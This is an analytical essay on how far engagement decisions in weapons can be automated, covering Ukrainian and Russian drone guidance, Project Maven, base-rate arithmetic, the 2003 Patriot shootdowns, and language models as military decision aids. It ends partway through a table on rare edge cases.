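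Measurements of position can also be partly correlated. If each has variance v and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n measurements is:

v × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If measurement errors each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten measurements has a variance of 0.28, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. Averaging more measurements can never reduce the variance below 0.2. A basic Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are independent, so it would underestimate the uncertainty in its estimates.

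As the drone gets closer, the target covers more pixels and the viewing angle changes, so later frames add some new information that helps detection. Adding a different type of sensor may help more. If a normal camera fails in 2% of scenes and an infrared camera fails in 5%, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in only 0.1%. But bad weather can undo this advantage. Fog, rain and snow can weaken both optical and infrared sensors, according to CSIS, and radar and microphones have their own limitations.

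### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance relies mainly on tracking, because the pilot has already picked the object on the screen. It helps with jamming and also with ordinary signal delay, which CSIS found can be two to three seconds on FPV drones. A lorry moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres in two and a half seconds.

The AI Incident Database reproduces a December 2025 New York Times report about a drone attack on a building in Borysivka. Jamming had made earlier drones crash before they could hit it. A pilot called Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. He flipped the switch that let the drone descend without outside guidance only after he and a colleague had compared its imagery with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building.

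The published strike rates come from people with different interests. The Christian Science Monitor cites a forecast a Ukrainian official gave Reuters. CSIS interviewed operators, officials and manufacturers. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk describes preliminary results from one brigade using modules from his company, The Fourth Law. The Bumblebee figure, which DroneXL (2026) repeats, comes from a sales pamphlet.

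| Date | Origin of the claim | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Ukrainian official | 30–50% in most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Early 2025 | CSIS study based on interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| After August 2025 | The Fourth Law, for one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| Reported January 2026 | Sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee | Not given | Over 70% |

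The agreement on 70–80% is limited evidence because three of the four rows are forecasts or manufacturers' claims, and CSIS relied partly on interviews with manufacturers. CSIS's figures are consistent with each other, though. An attacker needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%, which fits CSIS's separate report that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

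Hit rates may not all measure the same thing. Suppose 60% of the drones launched get close enough to lock on, and 80% of those hit. The maker can correctly claim an 80% hit rate after lock-on, but only 48% of the drones launched hit a target. A manufacturer described this problem in May 2025, saying that terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones but that crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target. He called the technology "raw" and described trouble following moving targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

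A hit can also be imprecise. CSIS reports that operators talked about a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone would probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Hit rates without terminal guidance are low partly because of jamming and inexperienced pilots, so an expert with a clear signal would gain less from the guidance.

For these reasons, terminal guidance probably raises hit rates substantially, particularly under jamming, but it has not been established that they rise fourfold or fivefold on average.

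### The buyer's test of September 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, have tested drones from seven companies under the same conditions. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the companies passed and were recommended for procurement, according to the ministry's report, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

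This result is better evidence than a sales pamphlet because the buyer chose the task and counted the hits. It also suggests progress since the complaints of May 2025, at least for larger drones. Those in the test had to measure more than ten inches and carry at least two kilograms.

Three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance. Six of the seven products passed, so it is unlikely that the typical product hit only half the time, but this result doesn't distinguish well between hit rates of 70% and 90%. The published criteria didn't require decoys, camouflage or bad weather, so the test covers favourable scenes better than the difficult 2%.

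The ministry also claims that successful strikes using AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. This is a count of hits, so much of the increase could come from using more drones. Either way, the technology had clearly spread. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones and that the state marketplace offered 46 AI products, including modules for recognising and locking on to targets. Ukraine's forces used more than 70 types of such systems. These are the ministry's counts, and they cover everything from simple lock-on software to more capable recognition.

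In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Both had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers can't disrupt. Given the 2026 figures, the institute's judgment is a poor description of the present, though it may have been correct when it was made.

Interceptors are another growing use. In August 2025, Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Azhnyuk had told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI. Maria Varenikova reported in a New York Times article, reposted by the blogger JL (2026), that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026.

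Detection is often easier in the air than on the ground, because the sky has no tractors or barns that could be mistaken for targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software can also respond to a target's manoeuvres and to gusts of wind faster than a pilot who sees a delayed picture. Dozens of successful interceptor strikes are still few compared with the number of drones Russia launches, and that count doesn't include the interceptors that missed.

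### What Russia fields

Russia's best-known tracking failure involves the Lancet-3, a loitering munition that gained machine vision in the second half of 2023. In combat footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War also cites reports of wider problems with the Lancet's lock-on mode in that period. The footage doesn't show the cause, but it is consistent with a tracker that accepted a measurement from the wrong object and then followed that object with high confidence.

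The weakness arises partly because simple lock-on software follows a patch of pixels, which can change completely when a vehicle drives into shadow or passes behind trees. According to Kyiv Independent, Azhnyuk says his company's newer software recognises the vehicle itself and so keeps tracking it. The improvement is plausible, but this is again a manufacturer's claim. The Lancet footage is good evidence that such failures occur, but it is nearly three years old, so it is a poor guide to how often they occur now.

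By May 2025, Russian developers said they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operator has chosen. Ukraine's modules provide much the same function.

The V2U is a more ambitious Russian drone. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Kateryna Bondar concluded that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but found enough computing power for recognition software. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings.

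Painting an aircraft's wings in known colours makes it much easier for a drone on the same side to recognise it.

The missing radio is strong evidence that no operator approves the V2U's attacks, although the finding comes from Russia's enemy. It is not evidence that the drone recognises targets well. CSIS says Russia has continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties, which would be consistent with poor detection or a high tolerance for mistakes. Opinions also differed on whether fully autonomous weapons existed. Only weeks or months earlier, Euromaidan Press had concluded from more than a dozen interviews that they did not yet exist.

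A camera on a Russian drone may be there for navigation rather than for recognising targets such as vehicles. The Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, has a new optical navigation system, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026). Such a system can help a drone find its way without satellites.

### Snow, jungle and a coat of paint

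Project Maven has a longer public record, and its early accuracy figures seem contradictory. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reported that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Special operators in Somalia, where Maven was first deployed, found it useless and disconnected it.

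Both figures could be true. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patches of ground, 100 of which contain a vehicle, and correctly classifies 80% of the patches with vehicles and 80% of those without. It finds 80 vehicles and raises 180 false alarms, so its accuracy is 80% but 69% of its detections are wrong. It is unclear whether this is what happened.

Maven's performance also fell when the surroundings changed, even when nobody was trying to deceive it. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. The algorithms later struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In reported tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for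 human analysts.

These figures describe old models, and the programme has since grown much larger. Kraus reports that on its busiest day of support for Ukraine, the corps used Maven to pass on 267 possible targets. The Maven Smart System combines Maven's detections with other intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Human analysts still reviewed and validated the AI's labels.

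Soldiers had once unplugged the software, so its increased use is some evidence that detection has improved, but use doesn't measure accuracy. The platform also saves time by combining data from many sources, so it could be worth using even if its detector were mediocre. MeriTalk reported that the US agency responsible for Maven's imagery models created formal evaluation criteria and accredited one of the models in 2025. Accreditation should make the models' quality easier to check inside the government, but it gives outsiders no newer figure to compare with the 30% and the 60%.

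Recent Ukrainian accounts suggest that detection software still struggles with difficult scenes. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. The software missed many Russian tanks in fields, even though it had been trained on plenty of footage of them. He expected it to improve with time.

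CSIS was more optimistic in early 2025, reporting that AI could identify decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But the same study lists inflatable tanks, false artillery and advanced camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition. The officer's account deserves more weight on this point because he was describing trials, while CSIS relied partly on manufacturers. An infrared camera can help identify some decoys by detecting whether a vehicle's engine has been running, but the enemy can defeat this by putting a heater inside the decoy.

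Opponents can also change how their real equipment looks. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Russian forces put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. They wanted the aircraft to look less like the images stored in a drone. It is unclear whether this worked, but paint is cheap, and a detector's makers have to discover the change before they can train the detector to handle it.

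Weather can disrupt tracking even without enemy interference. During a demonstration in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the target car, the Kyiv Independent reported. It recovered because later frames were clearer. In a real attack, the drone might not have had 20 minutes, and the car might have driven away.

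### The long tail of perception

Perception systems also face many kinds of rare cases. Tanks without turrets, repainted bombers and rain on a lens are each uncommon in the training data, but together they keep the miss rate well above what one would expect with voting across frames.

But people can agree afterwards on the right answer in most of these cases. Anyone who watches the Lancet footage can tell the armoured vehicle from the debris. Engineers can label the frames, collect similar ones, retrain the software and test whether it improved. The enemy will keep adding new cases, so this work never ends, but engineers can usually address the cases they find.

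A drone that loses its link and then explodes on the wrong object sends back no video of the mistake. The training data may therefore lack the failures most worth learning from, unless a second drone was filming.

Some identifications are hard even with good footage. Bondar told Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge collection of video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras, and that software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The head of the agency that runs Maven's imagery work said in 2025 that separating combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of information (Defense One, 2025). A sharper camera would help with uniforms and insignia, but not with differences that aren't visible.

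The captured tank in the example mission is a different problem. The drone already correctly recognises it as a tank, and another thousand frames would only increase its confidence in that classification.

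## The decision to engage

Deciding to attack requires a correct detection and a good deal of information that a detector doesn't provide. When the example drone recognises a tank, at least six other questions remain, and the video may not contain the answer to any of them.

| Question | A fact that could decide it | Why the video may not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tank hostile? | Friendly troops captured it this morning | It looks the same whoever is inside |
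| Has the crew surrendered, or is it too badly hurt to fight? | The gunner is unconscious | Armour hides the crew |
| Are there civilians nearby? | A family is sheltering in the next cellar | The roof is in the way |
| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | The tank is the last one guarding a bridge | Its military value depends on the commander's plan |
| Have the orders changed? | A ceasefire began at noon | The radio link is down |
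| Is it better to wait? | The tank will leave the village in two minutes | It hasn't happened yet |

Some of these questions come from the law of war. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists necessity, distinction and proportionality among the principles every lawful weapon must satisfy. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, and related rules protect fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

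No treaty specifies how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths, so two competent officers can study the same strike and disagree. This makes it difficult to train software on past decisions. Labelling a strike "proportionate" is harder than labelling a picture "tank", because it might take a lawyer an afternoon and another lawyer might reach the opposite conclusion.

Whether to wait is mostly a tactical question. Another minute might give the drone a better view or let civilians leave, but it might also let the tank escape or open fire. The decision depends on predicting what will happen next, which a detector's score can't do because it describes only the current frame.

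### Why more data helps less

Suppose friendly forces now operate 3% of the tanks in the search area, and these tanks look exactly like the rest. Software that uses only the video has to treat them all alike. It would be useless if it attacked none of them, but if it attacked them all, 3% of its attacks would hit friendly troops. More labelled pictures would not help, because information about who operates each tank has to come from outside the video.

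Outcomes are also hard to learn from. A tracker gets feedback with every frame, but after a strike, investigators may need weeks to establish who was in a targeted vehicle, and may never find out if the enemy holds the ground. When a drone holds fire, nobody learns what the attack would have done. The available record therefore consists mostly of strikes that went ahead, and few of those have a reliably established outcome.

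The questions also interact. Six questions with two possible answers each have 64 combinations, and with four possible answers each they have 4,096. Developers can't just collect examples for each question separately, because the answer to one can reverse what the answer to another implies. Waiting is usually right if civilians are crossing the road beside the tank, but it may be the worst choice if the tank is about to fire on them.

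Finally, the enemy adapts to whatever rule the software follows. If a drone holds fire whenever it sees raised hands, soldiers can raise their hands until it has passed. Its makers could program it to ignore raised hands, but then it would kill people who really were surrendering. Retraining can help a detector recognize repainted tanks, but it can't help it recognize false surrender as long as the real and fake gestures look identical on camera.

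Human operators aren't reliable either, since an operator watching the same video can't see into the turret. But the operator may remember from the morning's briefing that a friendly platoon was nearby, or call someone and ask, and so can use a fact that no designer thought to include. Commanders can also settle some questions before launch, for example by giving an order an expiry time or choosing an area that civilians have already left. The difficulty of automating the decision depends largely on how many questions they can settle in advance.

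### Base rates and the cost of a mistake

Even a good detector can be a poor basis for an attack when targets are rare. The table shows how a detector with 95% sensitivity (also called recall) and 95% specificity would perform on 2,000 vehicles. A specificity of 95% means that it correctly ignores 95% of the vehicles that aren't targets.

| | Half are targets | One in a hundred is a target |
|---|---|---|
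| Targets | 1,000 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Correct alarms | 950 | 19 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 16% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. A company could test it on equal numbers of tanks and tractors and truthfully report that 95% of its alarms were correct. If an army then bought it and used it on a busy road, about five alarms in six would be false.

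Whether 95% or 16% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the object is a proper target. If nothing is lost by holding fire, a strike is worthwhile when its expected gain exceeds its expected cost:

p × gain > (1 − p) × cost

If a wrongful strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the condition for striking becomes p > 99 × (1 − p), or p > 0.99. The drone should strike only if the probability that the strike is correct is above 99%. At 95%, the expected result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, a loss of four times the value of a correct strike.

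When one vehicle in a hundred is a target, a detector that catches 95% of targets can raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 harmless vehicles if 99% of its alarms are to be correct. The detector in the table raises one per 20. Repeated looks could close the gap if their errors were independent. Each alarm would then multiply the odds that the vehicle is a target by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The odds would start at 1:99 and rise to 19:99 after the first alarm, and the probability would pass 99% after the fourth. But more looks would not reduce the risk that friendly troops are inside the vehicle.

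The figure of 99 is an assumption, and people can reasonably dispute whether such harms belong on one scale. The 1977 Additional Protocol I, one of the main treaties on the law of war, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't define doubt as a percentage. A programmer who has to set a number in the software would be making a choice that the treaty leaves to judgment.

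Holding fire can also have a cost, particularly in defence. If L is the loss from failing to strike a real target, the threshold becomes:

p > cost ÷ (cost + gain + L)

If firing wrongly does 99 units of harm, firing correctly gains 1 and waiting loses nothing, the threshold is 99%, as before. If the object may be a missile that would sink a ship, the loss from waiting, L, might be 890, and the threshold drops to 10%. A drone looking for tanks on farmland can usually let a doubtful target go without much harm, but a ship's crew often can't. The same calculation can therefore support automatic fire in defence and restraint in attack, even with equally accurate sensors.

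### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system illustrates both the base-rate problem and the danger of holding fire. A Patriot battery uses a ground radar and interceptor missiles against aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

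*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would accept very high risks. The Patriot works lower down, in airspace that it often shares with friendly aircraft, so its software can mistake many more objects for a threat.

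Early studies found the Patriot's rules for engaging aircraft too brittle for automatic use, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control every step. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the Army's growing trust in automation, but he says his arguments had no effect.

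The Tornado, a British fighter-bomber with two crew, was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the software's rule for such missiles.

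The rule also depended on "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Patriot sent the signal and received no reply. Given its flight path and the missing reply, the track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

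Several safeguards were missing. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The designers had based the missile rule on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the British board of inquiry thought it should have been narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

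Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that the software would have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted within procedures and rules of engagement, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF. The board listed the IFF as one of eight contributory factors. This seems the better explanation, because a working code in the battery or a connection to headquarters might have prevented the launch despite the fault.

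Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The F/A-18 case began with a false missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that when several Patriot radars near each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. After the loss of the Tornado, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that officers could take a second look before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready.

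According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready removed the last obstacle, and the system fired. The interceptor then switched on its own seeker to find a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The safeguard depended on the officer remembering how two settings worked together while a missile appeared to be on its way.

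The Patriot had performed much better against missiles. Patriots fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriots mistakenly launched missiles at two of those friendly flights, or about one in 20,500. Yet those two launches made up 18% of the Patriots' eleven engagements.

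*Machine Failing* gives three incidents in twelve engagements, or 25%, because it includes the F-16. Either way, the error rate was tiny per flight but high per engagement. Not every flight passed within view of a Patriot, but many passed several, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations.

The eleven launches may still have been worthwhile overall. Nine correct launches outweigh two wrong ones if a wrong launch does less than four and a half times as much harm as a correct one prevents, and a single ballistic missile on a crowded base could have killed many people. But all nine correct launches were against ballistic missiles. By these counts, the rule for anti-radiation missiles led to one launch in the war, which hit the Tornado.

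It is debatable whether these were failures of decision or of perception. The Patriot mistook an aircraft for a missile in one case and detected a nonexistent missile in the other. Both began with a detection error, so they are weak evidence that decisions are harder than detection. But the crews also lacked information from outside the radar, and the rules for acting on a doubtful track did not account for thousands of friendly aircraft. A better rule could have prevented the deaths even with the same radar, for example by requiring a second source before firing at something that might be an aircraft.

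Some of the situations were foreseeable. *Machine Failing* reports that testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the flaw remained and crews didn't learn about it in training. IFF had also performed badly in many exercises. The ghost tracks are closer to a true edge case, because they arose from an arrangement of radars that would have been hard to discover during development.

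The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot. *Machine Failing* casts doubt on how much this would have helped, since even an experienced crew would have had very little time or information with which to overrule the system. People also make these mistakes without an automatic mode. The F-16 pilot misidentified the Patriot battery, and in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines that case and the downing of two more airliners, in 2014 and 2020. Since people may decide badly under the same pressure, a fair test of an automated decision compares it with what they would do.

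### Cummings's ladder

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) gives an influential explanation of why some tasks are easier to automate than others. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who was then a professor at Duke University, extended a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen into four kinds of reasoning, in order of increasing uncertainty.

| Step | What it involves | Example |
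|---|---|---|
| Skill | Fast, practised responses to what the senses or sensors report | Keeping an aircraft steady |
| Rule | Picking a stored procedure and following it | Working through a checklist after a fire warning |
| Knowledge | Imagining how a plan would turn out when no rule quite fits | Landing an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines |
| Expertise | Quick judgment under the greatest uncertainty | Choosing whether to release a weapon |

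Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate if the sensors are good enough, because they are repetitive and give constant feedback. Rule-based tasks are also good candidates. For example, the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, could already land itself if it lost communications. At higher levels of reasoning, it may be unclear which rule applies, or the rules may be incomplete. Cummings argued that computers in 2017 could not reproduce knowledge-based reasoning or expertise, and that progress was slow.

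The Tornado case fits the ladder well. The Patriot's software followed a rule about flight paths and IFF replies in a situation that required knowledge. A person with time to think might have noticed that a friendly base lay along the track, that aircraft were returning to it, and that IFF sets break down.

Some of the evidence for the ladder is out of date. Cummings cited software that identified objects in images with 60–70% accuracy from among 1,000 categories. Since then, the best systems have passed 90% on the standard test with that many categories. She also wrote that data-driven algorithms "cannot generalize" and can consider only variables that their designers identified early on. That claim is too strong for today's language models, which can often respond sensibly to situations that nobody described to them in advance.

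Cummings's central example has lasted better. She thought an autonomous drone could conceivably hit a fixed target on a military base with a high probability of success, but she doubted that it could establish from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. Better image recognition helps with identifying the person, but whether the weapon would kill anyone else still depends on people the camera may not show, such as those behind a wall.

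### Automated dogfights

Air combat is a harder test for the ladder, because fighter pilots need years to become good at it. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a series of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. Shield AI, which is now competing to supply the Collaborative Combat Aircraft software, later bought Heron.

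The program had the advantage of exact data on the opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate with its sensors. It could also fly straight at the other aircraft and fire from the front, a tactic pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The result showed that software could outfly a skilled pilot in that simulation, but it was weak evidence that it could do so in real flight.

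DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 at close range. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce which side won. The test was still much stronger evidence than the simulation because the software had to fly a real aircraft and follow safety rules, although nobody fired a weapon.

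In a dogfight, a human expert makes many decisions quickly and largely by intuition, such as when to turn and when to give up speed for position. The dogfights fit the ladder fairly well if its top is defined by uncertainty, as Cummings intended, because the opponent was always hostile, the sky contained no civilians, and the goal never changed. They would contradict it if the top were simply whatever takes a human years to master.

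The clear goal also made training possible. Developers could score each simulated fight by who hit whom, restart it at once and run it an enormous number of times. They could create rare positions instead of waiting for them to occur. A simulator could easily render the captured tank, but its designers would first have to think of the situation and establish the right answer. The dogfight programs never had to determine whether to attack the other aircraft, because the people who set up the fight had already decided that.

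### Close-in missile defence

Defence against incoming missiles is a stronger counterexample, because the weapon does choose whether to fire. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries by then had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes for attacks that leave people too little time to respond. Examples include Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets.

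These systems need little information because a few measurements are enough to settle most of the relevant questions. *Warfare* gives direction and speed as examples of what Iron Dome uses to judge whether an object is a valid target. A rocket can't surrender, and it usually has no one on board. Waiting is rarely better when impact is seconds away. Debris may still fall on civilians, and a friendly aircraft may cross the line of fire, but commanders can reduce these risks by choosing where to place the weapon and when to switch it on.

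Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people approving each shot could be overwhelmed. He objects to using the same mode in unsuitable surroundings. Safeguard's logic made sense at the edge of space but became dangerous near an air base, even though the basic decision was still whether to fire at an approaching object.

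Missile defence and the dogfights show that some decisions to use force can be automated. In both cases, people had first narrowed the decision by setting a clear goal and either using a realistic simulator or limiting the range of situations. Automation becomes difficult again when a system has to detect that it has left those conditions. The Patriot worked against all nine missiles but couldn't reliably distinguish the Tornado from a missile.

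### Language models as decision-makers

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read orders, combine reports and discuss the law of war, which a detector can't do. Given a written report that friendly troops had captured a tank at a crossroads, a capable model could probably work out that a drone shouldn't attack the tank there. This would remove one obstacle to automating the decision, because programmers would no longer have to foresee every combination of circumstances and write a rule for it.

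So far, companies mainly promote uses that support human decisions. Wood and colleagues describe language models that suppliers advertise for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining a changing situation to analysts. MetaConstellation, from the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and social media, and users can question it in plain language. Palantir says it can also make recommendations. In these uses a person still makes the final choice, but the way a program presents the options may influence it.

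Researchers have begun to test what language models would choose in simulated conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares how well models follow the legal rules on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate. The two are worth measuring separately because a model could select only military targets and still accept far too many civilian deaths around them. The study also examines regional bias, which could lead a model to judge the same strike differently depending on where it takes place.

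*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* justifies such tests partly on the grounds that the models' behavior is hard to predict. Predictability matters more for a weapon than for most other software. If a small change in wording can change a model's recommendation, a legal review of one version of a prompt offers little assurance about another.

Language models could also affect decisions above the level of a single strike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) concerns the danger that advice from models the public can already buy would intensify a conflict. When a model advises a government on a crisis, people have hours or days to question its reasoning, whereas a model on a drone might have to act within seconds, without human review.

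A simulated conflict can show that a model makes bad decisions more easily than it can show that the model makes good ones. If a model chooses unlawful targets when the scenario states the facts plainly, that is a good reason not to trust it with a weapon. Good choices are less informative, because the designers have already put the decisive facts into the text. In a real engagement, the report about the captured tank may be late, wrong or missing. The model would also have to work out whether a message is genuine, since an enemy could falsely report that its own tanks had been captured.

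Language models therefore help most where the information exists but is scattered or difficult to interpret. The Tornado is a plausible example. People elsewhere in the coalition knew that aircraft were returning to the base, and software that combined this information might have warned the crew. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so a language model at the battery would have had the same radar track and the same lack of response from the aircraft's IFF.

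## Why rare situations dominate the remaining errors

Software usually gets good at common situations first because most of its training examples show them. As errors in common situations disappear, rare situations account for a growing share of the remaining errors, even if the software gets no worse at handling them. The size of that share depends on a few quantities that are easy to vary in a calculation but mostly unknown for a real weapon.

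### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the example drone makes its own engagement decisions, and an error is either an attack it shouldn't have made or a failure to attack when it should have. There are 1,000 kinds of edge case. The captured tank is one kind, and a crew climbing out with their hands up is another. Each kind arises on average once in 100,000 engagements, so together they make up:

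1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1% of engagements

The developers have records of 10,000 engagements. The probability that a particular kind appears in none of them is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90.5%

The records therefore contain about 95 of the kinds (9.5%). The other 905 have never appeared, and they will make up about 0.905% of future engagements.

Suppose the software errs in 0.1% of familiar cases and 50% of unseen ones, and that one recorded example makes a kind of case familiar. The table shows what happens in the next 100,000 engagements.

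| | Engagements | Error rate | Errors | Errors if the software becomes ten times better at familiar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 99,095 | 0.1% | 99 | 10 |
| Unseen cases | 905 | 50% | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.55% | 551 | 462 |

Unseen cases account for 452 of the 551 errors, or about 82%, although they make up less than 1% of engagements. Halving the error rate on unseen cases would reduce total errors by 41%, while cutting the error rate on familiar cases tenfold, which might take years of work, would reduce them by only 16%.

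### When the result fails

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Total error rate | Share of errors from unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55% | 82% |
| Error rate on familiar cases is 1% | 1.44% | 31% |
| Error rate on familiar cases is 5% | 5.41% | 8% |
| Error rate on unseen cases is 5% | 0.14% | 31% |
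| 100 kinds of edge case instead of 1,000 | 0.15% | 31% |
| 100,000 recorded engagements | 0.28% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 recorded engagements | 0.10% | Less than 0.1% |

Rare situations cause most of the remaining errors only when software already handles common situations very well and does much worse in ones it hasn't encountered. A drone that gets 5% of ordinary cases wrong would benefit far more from improvement on those cases than on rare ones.

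In the last row, a million records practically eliminate the problem only because every kind in the example is equally rare. Real edge cases probably vary a great deal in how often they occur. Suppose instead that the same 1% of engagements consists of four equal groups. Each kind in the first group arises once in 10,000 engagements, each kind in the second once in 100,000, each kind in the third once in a million, and each kind in the fourth once in ten million.

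| Recorded engagements | Unseen cases as a share of future engagements | Share of errors from unseen cases |
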